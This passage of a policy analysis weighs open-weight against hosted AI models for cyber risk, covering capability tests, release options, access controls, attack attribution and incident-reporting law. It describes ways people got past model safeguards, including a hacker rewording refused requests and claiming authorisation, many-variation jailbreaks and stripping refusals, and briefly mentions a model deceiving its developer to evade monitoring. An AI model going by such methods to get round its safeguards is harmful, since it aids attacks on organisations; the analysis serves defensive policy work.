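AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that two proprietary models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did not match it. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a multi-step test, in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It never ran code of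 its own choosing on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20 of them.

GLM-5.3 came closer in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but others also rate the model highly. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though the leading models did better. An ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April was therefore at least partly available for download about five months later.

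### Reasons to keep weights private

A developer can reverse a decision to keep weights private, but not a decision to publish them. Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Copies of released weights stay in circulation indefinitely, which is a good reason for caution. But the risk they add falls once someone else publishes an equally capable model, so the strength of this reason depends on how far ahead the model is. At the pace AISI measured, a developer that publishes first may be responsible for several months of additional risk rather than for all future misuse. Attacks during those months could still do serious damage if defenders need that time to repair software.

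Zhang also argues that attackers may benefit more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one of many possible exploits to succeed, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Early polling suggests that many experts expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The argument is weaker for flaws that a defender can find with the same model and fix before release, and stronger for hospitals and small firms that run old software and install updates late.

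Private use also leaves no provider records. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues more broadly that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the Chinese models' makers do not report criminal misuse. One of his examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that reported the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used.

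That case shows that the model behind a serious attack can go unnamed, but not that Chinese models are harder to trace, because the model may not have been Chinese. Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and writing malware. The timing suggests that the models helped, although the groups might have expanded anyway. If the groups used DeepSeek's hosted service, DeepSeek may have had records that it didn't publish. Requiring hosts to report misuse would address that problem. Keeping weights private would help only with attackers who would otherwise run the model privately, because then there is no host to report anything.

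The remaining argument for restriction is that investigators may never trace the harm from a release back to the model. A developer that waits for proof of misuse before changing its policy could wait forever, even if the misuse is real. A lack of known misuse is therefore weak support for releasing the next model. But the difficulty of tracing misuse isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist, and a developer that assumed they did would be treating every failed investigation as evidence against open weights.

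### Reasons to publish

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but said that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a turbulent and expensive period of repairs. He still thinks predictions of disaster were exaggerated. To illustrate the obstacles to turning a flaw into real harm, he describes an exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It steals files from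 anyone who opens a certain web page in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

Lambert regards the warnings about open weights as a prediction that events can refute. How strongly they can refute it depends on how often investigators can identify the model behind an attack. Suppose a release causes 20 additional attacks in its first few months, and investigators can name a privately run model in 15% of cases. The chance that they name it in none of the 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so finding no cases would be good evidence against harm on that scale. If they can name it in only 5% of cases, the chance rises to 36%. If the release causes only five additional attacks, the chance of finding none is 44% even when investigators can name the model in 15% of cases.

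A lack of traced attacks is therefore better evidence against a disaster than against a modest rise in crime. A disaster would also raise the total number of breaches, whether or not anyone could name the model. Lambert's claim that early warnings were exaggerated is reasonably well supported as of late October, but the evidence can't show that GLM-5.3 has done little harm. Black October doesn't settle how much harm it has done either, because we can rarely tell from a published flaw whether a person, a hosted model or an open-weight model found it, and many of the finders were presumably defenders.

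In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in a newsletter on the legal website Lawfare, Tom Uren (2026) makes a different argument. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. His main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research studied a copy of the hacker's working folder and found that the prompts were often vague and the model filled in the technical details. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and got what he wanted.

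If an unskilled attacker can get this much help from hosted models, open weights add less risk for ordinary hacking than the argument about missing safeguards implies. Uren thinks the same person could now manage with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. But the providers of the hosted models had a chance to notice the campaign and close the accounts, which they would not have had if the attacker had run Qwen locally. Uren also moves too quickly from "we can't keep these models from attackers forever" to "we shouldn't try". His own recommendation, better security, takes time to carry out, and keeping the models from attackers for several months would provide some of that time.

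A country that restricts its own developers may also gain little if others keep publishing. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and an American ban on publishing weights would not have affected it. But a developer can argue that its release adds little only if the model is no better than what people can already download. Z.AI could not argue this for GLM-5.3, which was ahead of every other open-weight model.

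Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that NVIDIA would benefit if many companies trained and ran models but none was strong enough to make its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to proprietary models, so cheap open-weight models threaten their sales. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the government tests, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong.

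### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-documented case of defenders relying on an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent logs of more than 17,000 events left by the attacking agents to leading hosted models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of working attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

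Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline of the attack, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The company also kept the logs, which included stolen credentials, on its own systems. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whether a hosted or an open-weight model had attacked it, but it could replace the stolen keys and rebuild the affected machines without knowing.

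Hugging Face did not name the hosted models that had failed. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East identifies one as Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had a version without the same filters, Mythos 5, but offered it only to about 150 approved organisations, and Hugging Face was not among them. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme. Yadav argues that companies drawing up such lists cannot predict who will be attacked next, and that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has little chance of getting on one. He therefore wants most countries to build their cyber defences on open models.

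The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse to read attack code. But it does little to justify publishing a more powerful model than GLM-5.2, which was already available and was capable enough, although it was months behind the best proprietary models. A hosted service with better checks on its customers could have avoided the refusals, but many victims would still hesitate to send stolen passwords to another company during an emergency.

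Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Four days later, Boudier (2026) turned this advice into a guide on the company's website, *Be Ready Before the Attack*. The advice suits Hugging Face's business, but it is also sensible, because defenders need to know before an intrusion whether a model will refuse to help or be too large for the available hardware.

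### Release options

Uncertainty about past attacks should matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that is clearly better at hacking than anything people can already download. The developer can't learn from the record of similar open-weight models, because there are none, and can't rely on attribution to reveal a mistake in time. If the model only matches existing ones, knowing who used which model in last year's attacks would rarely change the decision, because attackers would still have close substitutes if it were withheld.

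**Testing before release** doesn't require attribution. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot was due to release the weights by 27 July. That left at most four days, which is enough time to warn people but hardly enough to fix any problems the tests found. Developers should also test a version of the model with its trained refusals removed, because that is what attackers will run. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and noted that its results were therefore a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

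Zhang's proposal would make such tests easier to interpret. Before testing, a developer would describe the attacker it has in mind using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five with rented servers, moderate funds, some skill with AI and little knowledge of its targets. For this group, the test should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. Even AISI's choice of five attempts per task implies something about an attacker's budget and patience.

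In a survey of twelve developers' safety policies, Zhang found that some describe attackers in detail and others not at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, had published almost nothing of the kind. Developers can use attacker profiles without attributing past attacks, but good case files would make the profiles more realistic. BOSSAI's operator, for instance, was short of computing power, so a test that gave the model unlimited computing power would overestimate what that attacker could do. Developers would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Zhang leaves that question open.

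**Delaying the weights** doesn't require attribution either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking tests but held back the weights for two weeks while approved security partners evaluated it. Two weeks is short compared with the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, and many organisations take longer than that to install updates. In the earlier *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months between proprietary and open models a good balance. But he meant the delay that results from open-weight developers being behind, which shrinks if they catch up, unlike a deliberate delay.

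A developer could also offer a model only through its own service at first and publish the weights later. It could see from attackers' prompts how they use the model, but only during the hosted period. This is the only form of delay in which attribution helps, and attribution is comparatively easy while the model is hosted. Attackers who know that the weights are coming may wait for them, so seeing little misuse during the hosted period would be weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe.

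*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. As one intermediate option, De Gregorio suggests publishing most of a model but requiring a licence or identity check for the parts most useful for hacking. He concedes that this is technically difficult. Finding a flaw to fix it takes largely the same skills as finding one to exploit it, so it isn't clear which parts a developer would restrict.

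**Safeguards that resist alteration** would work without anyone tracing an attack, if developers could make them last. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that some methods can already reduce the risk meaningfully. Current models are still far from having lasting safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even a partial improvement might help against attackers like BOSSAI's operator, whose altered models were less capable and made mistakes, but it would do little against a state with its own AI researchers.

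**Marks in outputs or weights** can help with attribution. A watermark in a model's output can help identify text from a hosted service, but someone running a model privately can disable it. Many outputs in an intrusion are also short commands, which leave little room for a hidden pattern. If a mark in the weights survives fine-tuning, it could help investigators prove that a file on a seized computer descends from a particular release, but they need the file first. Since everyone downloads the same weights, the mark would identify the model and not the person who ran it. Giving each customer a differently marked copy could reveal who leaked it, but only if the developer checked identities and customers didn't pass copies on anonymously.

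**Monitoring after release** depends on attribution more than any other option does. A developer can watch for altered versions on public platforms, ask hosts about misuse and read incident reports, but it can't see private copies, which create most of the marginal risk. If it discovers a serious problem, it can only warn defenders and change its plans for the next model. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing or delay, although it is the only way to find out whether either worked.

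### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most of its duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft. These duties don't depend on attribution, because they apply before anyone has traced an attack. De Gregorio, writing about a draft of the Act's code of practice, found two weaknesses. It was unclear whether a model counts as open-source if its developer publishes the weights but not the training data, and the code's provisions on securing weights and monitoring models did little about copies that were already public.

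No general US law requires developers to get approval before publishing weights. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks, but leaves the release decision to them. The federal order against Anthropic in June showed that the government can restrict foreign access to particular models, and a developer under such an order could hardly publish the weights. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they became nearly as capable as proprietary ones.

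China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They can apply to Z.AI's chat service there, but not to a criminal in another country who has downloaded GLM-5.3. An American or European rule on publishing model weights would not affect that copy either, though it might influence which models Western companies release.

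## Setting access controls for hosted models

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, refuse some of their requests, watch for abuse and keep records. These access controls can prevent attacks with a hosted model and also determine how much investigators will find afterwards. The main objection is that strict controls push attackers towards open-weight models on private hardware, where no provider sees their activity.

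### What each control adds

Identity checks make it harder to come back after a ban. A banned user can open a new account in minutes if all it takes is an email address, but needs another passport if the provider asks for one. If the document is genuine, the police also get a name. But criminals have ways around these checks, and the security company Flashpoint tracks advertisements for such methods. One group in Anthropic's September report sent people to imitation verification pages that relayed a real identity check. When the victim passed the check, the group captured the verified session. If attackers got into an AI account this way, investigators would trace it to a real person who knew nothing about the attack.

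Providers use refusals to stop individual requests and monitoring to find patterns across many of them. Anthropic describes a jailbreaking method in which an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of the same request, since the model may accept one. Hundreds in a row are hard to explain innocently, even if any one of them might look like curiosity. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers could use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The closed model's provider might then see only the prompt that works.

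Some safeguards also make it harder to tell which model answered. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Anthropic's service can block a risky query to Fable 5 and pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, but attacks are presumably concentrated in those sessions. An attacker's settings could therefore list Fable 5 even though Opus 4.8 wrote the replies used in the attack, and an investigator would need the session records to notice.

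Limits on resale keep an account tied to a customer the provider has checked. They won't stop a dishonest reseller, but they let the provider close the account without proving that anyone used it for an attack. They matter even for services that seem unconnected to the large providers. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers may have unknowingly left records with the providers of those models.

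Short-lived keys limit the damage from theft. The ShinyHunters criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. If it had expired after seven days, they would have had to steal its replacement to continue.

A provider needs logs to monitor use across sessions, and almost everything it can later tell an investigator depends on them, though keeping logs does not prevent misuse by itself.

### The access programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI

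Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their cyber safeguards for security workers they have vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity check; for organisations, multi-factor login and keys replaced every seven days |
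| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations, governments | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Review of identity and intended use |
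| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, research into vulnerabilities | Separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration number. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier.

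OpenAI's contract for trusted access forbids customers from sharing or selling their access and requires them to report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. The company acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

The two Daybreak tiers unlock very different amounts of help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results for advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, responded to 95%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% under Daybreak Blue, so someone who got into Blue with a false identity would have gained almost no extra help with these requests. Blue doesn't relax the safeguards for OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

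Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. OpenAI decides on retention separately from approval, so an approved customer may also have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps no prompts.

The strictest tiers help with actor attribution by narrowing the list of suspects. If investigators trace an attack to an account with Red Team Access, they can start with at most 75 people, all members of a team that the organisation named in its application. But membership also makes an organisation a target for attackers who want its access. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It didn't reach the model, but it had already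 stolen one vendor's keys to several providers' models.

### Who may read the prompts

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models set off a dispute with business customers. By default, the company's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and they can't alter the log that records their access. But Forrester points out that the rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Many customers also work under laws that restrict who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders to these customers, however careful they are.

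Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends retention by arguing that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss some attacks. As a compromise, it proposes keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated system searches them for signs of misuse or stolen keys and sends any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. In early December the system was not yet generally available, and eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention in the meantime.

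OpenAI had announced a similar system a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff learn the category and severity of an alert but see the text only if the customer chooses to share it. Staff can still act against the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

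These systems move the evidence from the provider to the customer. If a thief uses a bank's key, the bank has the transcript and a good reason to help investigators. If the customer is the attacker, it can refuse to help and may be able to delete the transcript. Attacks by customers should be rare, since both companies offer these systems only to eligible business customers. A more common problem may be that a provider can no longer search all of its traffic. When a provider says its model played no part in an attack, investigators should ask whether it could search the logs that its customers hold.

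### Defenders, small firms and foreign users

Safeguards that stop attackers also stop some defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse a break-in at the company. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. Two days is too long to wait during an intrusion, so the programmes mainly help organisations that apply beforehand. Anthropic warns that even approved users should expect some mistaken refusals.

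AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards one morning and approved by the company within three hours, though one case is weak evidence of the usual wait. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with published work and an organisation behind them. Anthropic's current rules also favour established firms. A small testing company without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Independent testers can't apply for Red Team Access at all.

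Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some researchers have given up on the American models and are moving to open-source models, some of them Chinese, which are more flexible and run locally.

An applicant's location can also count against it. The October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to give up its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A well-run security firm could be turned down for any of these reasons without having done anything wrong. Anthropic says it wants to spread these capabilities as widely as it responsibly can and is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

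That will not reassure everyone, because the same government can withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the June restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models also cut off American users, because the company couldn't quickly tell them from foreign ones. Companies and governments in allied countries had no warning. Better identity checks would have spared the American users, but would also make it easier to exclude only foreigners next time. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

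### Will attackers move to open-weight models?

Cost, refusals and the difficulty of the attack all affect whether an attacker stops using hosted models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that a weaker model may still be good enough, because an attacker can run it for longer or give it a better harness.

Suppose a hosted model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an open-weight model costs $46 and succeeds a tenth of the time. The costs match the British AI Security Institute's estimates for a simulated company network, but the success rates are invented. On average, a successful attack costs $170 with the hosted model and $460 with the open-weight one. Now suppose new controls block some of the hosted attempts that would have succeeded, and a blocked attempt costs as much as a complete one. If the controls block three quarters of those attempts,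 the average cost of a successful hosted attack rises to $680, making the open-weight model cheaper. The two options cost the same when the controls block about 63%.

Real attackers also care about reliability and privacy. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company that monitors criminal forums, found users complaining that safeguards made attacks inconsistent. One called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". The company reports a shift towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum users accept that these are less capable, but value running them locally, where a provider can't cut off the session.

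BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, by contrast, suggests that plenty of criminals still want public models. Over 77% of the more than 7,400 AI-related posts it studied on underground sites were about getting round those models' restrictions. But someone who is happy with an uncensored model doesn't need to ask for a jailbreak, so the posts probably exaggerate the share of criminals who use hosted models. ReliaQuest itself also found a market in discounted premium accounts, which would hardly exist if everyone had stopped using hosted models.

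Forum posts aren't attacks, and both companies sell security services. There is less evidence from actual operations. The BOSSAI operator switched to altered local models after refusals, and the attacker whose server Unit 42 found relied on DeepSeek after OpenAI's models had refused some requests. Lee quotes the chief analyst of TeamT5, who called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails" after seeing Chinese state-linked groups adopt it. These cases make it likely that safeguards influence some attackers' choices, but nobody has measured how many switch. An attacker who moves from OpenAI to DeepSeek's own service still depends on a company that could keep records.

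A provider can't judge its controls by the share of attacks that investigators trace. In the table's invented example, the provider keeps better records after a rule change, so investigators can trace 70% of attacks that use hosted models, up from 60%. They can trace 20% of attacks that use private models both before and after the change.

| | Before | After, if 25 attackers give up | After, if none give up |
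|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with hosted models | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Attacks with private models | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| All attacks | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Attacks traced | 52 | 30 | 40 |
| Share traced | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The share of attacks traced falls from 52% to 40% in both outcomes. In one, the controls have prevented a quarter of all attacks, and the number of untraced attacks has fallen slightly, from 48 to 45. In the other, they have prevented none, and the number of untraced attacks has risen to 60. The share traced therefore can't show on its own whether the controls worked. A provider could even raise it by dropping its safeguards, because attackers would return to a service that records them.

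The number of attacks doesn't fully measure whether access controls work, because attackers who switch to weaker models may do less damage. A regulator should start with successful attacks and the harm they cause, and treat traceability as a separate benefit.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that hosting lets developers track use and cut it off, but argues that access controls "fall apart" once capable models are widely available. This is a strong argument against strictly refusing tasks that a free model does equally well, because those refusals mostly inconvenience defenders. The argument is much weaker for the strongest hosted models. The group that attacked thirty companies to reach an unreleased Claude evidently expected it to be more useful than an open-weight model.

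### Asking several companies about one attack

An investigator who doesn't know which model an attacker used may have to ask a dozen companies to search their logs. Suppose the intruder in the hospital example uploaded a file named with ten random letters and digits, and the companies searched for that name. There are 36¹⁰ such names, or about 3.7 quadrillion. If the logs contain ten billion of them, the chance that one matches by coincidence is about 1 in 366,000. Searching for a common command would be useless, because it would also match many unrelated sessions.

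Sending the file name to every company would reveal details of an unsolved break-in, and asking the companies for their logs would expose their customers. Comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, partly solves this. A hash hides a random file name well, but not an internet address. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common kind, so a company could hash them all and see which one matches.

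Private set intersection avoids this weakness. The hospital turns each trace *x* into a number, *h*(*x*), and raises it to a secret power *a*. The provider does the same to each item *y* from its logs, with its own secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power, giving

*h*(*x*)ᵃᵇ and *h*(*y*)ᵃᵇ.

These are equal if *x* and *y* are the same, and otherwise almost certainly differ. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work backwards to *h*(*x*), so neither side can read the items that don't match. The hospital and the provider should both learn about any match, so that the provider can preserve the transcript. The police could then ask for the account details through the usual legal process.

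To run this search, a provider would have to extract file names and addresses from an enormous number of conversations, although it could limit the search to the hours around the attack. The method finds only exact matches, so it fails if the harness renames the file. If customers hold their own logs, the search has to run in their storage. Someone also has to vet the people who request searches, because an attacker could pose as a victim to find out whether a provider had any record of the attack.

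Anthropic already passes findings to authorities and industry partners, and it contributed results from its study of 832 banned accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. That helps describe attackers in general but doesn't help solve a particular case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Those members were large American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so an investigator would still have to approach DeepSeek, Z.AI and the smaller hosts separately.

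*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would also include cloud companies. Governments would set it up in the public interest, following the example of the Global Signal Exchange, which pools warnings about online scams. Private matching would suit such a body because a victim could submit one query instead of a dozen. The proposal leaves open who could submit queries and what would persuade a company to answer when the result might embarrass it.

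### Hosts of open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can use all the same controls as the host of a proprietary model, but the model's developer has less power to require them. Anthropic applies its policies for its strongest models on every cloud platform that offers them, because a platform can't get those models without Anthropic's agreement. DeepSeek has much less control over hosts that have already downloaded its weights, so each host chooses its own controls. Some, such as DigitalOcean and Hugging Face, keep no prompts by default.

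A host could help investigators without storing readable conversations. It could record the customer, the time and the exact version of the weights, which would be enough to identify the access route and often the model, but not what the customer asked for. It could also use a secret key to make coded versions of the file names and internet addresses in each reply, keep those and delete the text. Months later, it could check whether they match traces found on a victim's systems. Customers wouldn't have perfect privacy, because the host could use its key to test guesses about what a reply contained, but these records would expose far less than a stored transcript.

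Strict rules for these hosts would also push attackers elsewhere. They could take the same weights to a less careful host in another country, or rent a machine and run the model themselves, and they would lose little capability because the model is the same. This is a good reason to prefer light record-keeping to heavy refusals here, since customers have no reason to leave over a control they never notice.

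Platforms that distribute weights have a different role, because they may never see the model in use. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The platform took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many altered models remain, and Stokel-Walker questions how it applies its content policy. The tags don't show how many of these models are good at hacking, and people also use uncensored models for fiction or research. Removing a model makes it harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

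Download records might still help an investigation. If the police seize a machine with a rare altered model on it, a platform that logs downloads could list the accounts that downloaded that model. The list would provide useful leads if the model had 40 downloads, but would be nearly worthless if it had 400,000. Either way, the attacker might have got the files from someone else.

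## Applying reporting duties and liability when the model is uncertain

Most laws on AI incidents place duties on the developer of the model involved. The developer can carry out these duties if it knows its model took part, as OpenAI did after the intrusion at Hugging Face. If nobody can identify the model, it is unclear who has to report the attack, and the victim has no developer to sue.

### Who has to report an attack

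Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to comply with Article 55.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
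| Main triggers for a cyberattack | Death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from an attack the model carried out without meaningful human oversight |
| Link to the model | Direct or indirect; under the code, a reasonable suspicion that the model's involvement caused the harm is enough | The developer's work on the model, including its release, must have contributed materially to the harm |
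| Deadline | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a cybersecurity breach, once the developer knows its model was involved | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |

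Few known attacks would reach California's threshold. The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 potentially affected 17 organisations, but a person directed it and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The theft of patient records in the hospital example would not qualify either, though it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

Many open-weight models are also too small to reach the EU and California compute thresholds. The LameHug malware called a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model of that size trained on 25 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²), or 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the EU threshold and about a twentieth of California's. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a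 systemic risk, but California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

De Gregorio points out that the EU Act covers any model made available in the EU, for example on Hugging Face, so a Chinese developer can have duties there without a European office. But a developer that only publishes weights has no prompts to search, so it has to hear about an attack from someone else. Under the code, developers should look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. An open-weight developer could do all of this. For example, it could read a report like Acronis's on the BOSSAI network and ask the investigators which weights they found.

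SB 53 contains no similar duty to look. Members of the public can report an incident through a state website, described on the Governor's Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. They may pass reports to lawmakers and other government bodies, but the law doesn't mention passing them to the model's developer.

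Under both sets of rules, developers that know more therefore have greater obligations. A company that monitors its hosted model closely will find incidents and have to report them, while one that publishes weights and doesn't follow the news may have nothing to report. If a regulator judged models by the number of reports, it would penalise good monitoring.

Under California's SB 53, someone who removes a large model's refusals with a little extra training is not a "frontier developer", because they did not use enough computing power. The original developer has to report incidents involving "its" models, but the law doesn't settle whether the altered copy is still one of them.

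The duty to report can be unclear even when the model is known. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the intrusion triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four triggers in California's law require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks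 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### What a victim would have to prove

To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. After a cyberattack, this means showing that the attacker used the developer's model, that the model's help led to the harm, and that better safeguards would have prevented it. Civil courts usually require the victim to show that each point is more likely true than not.

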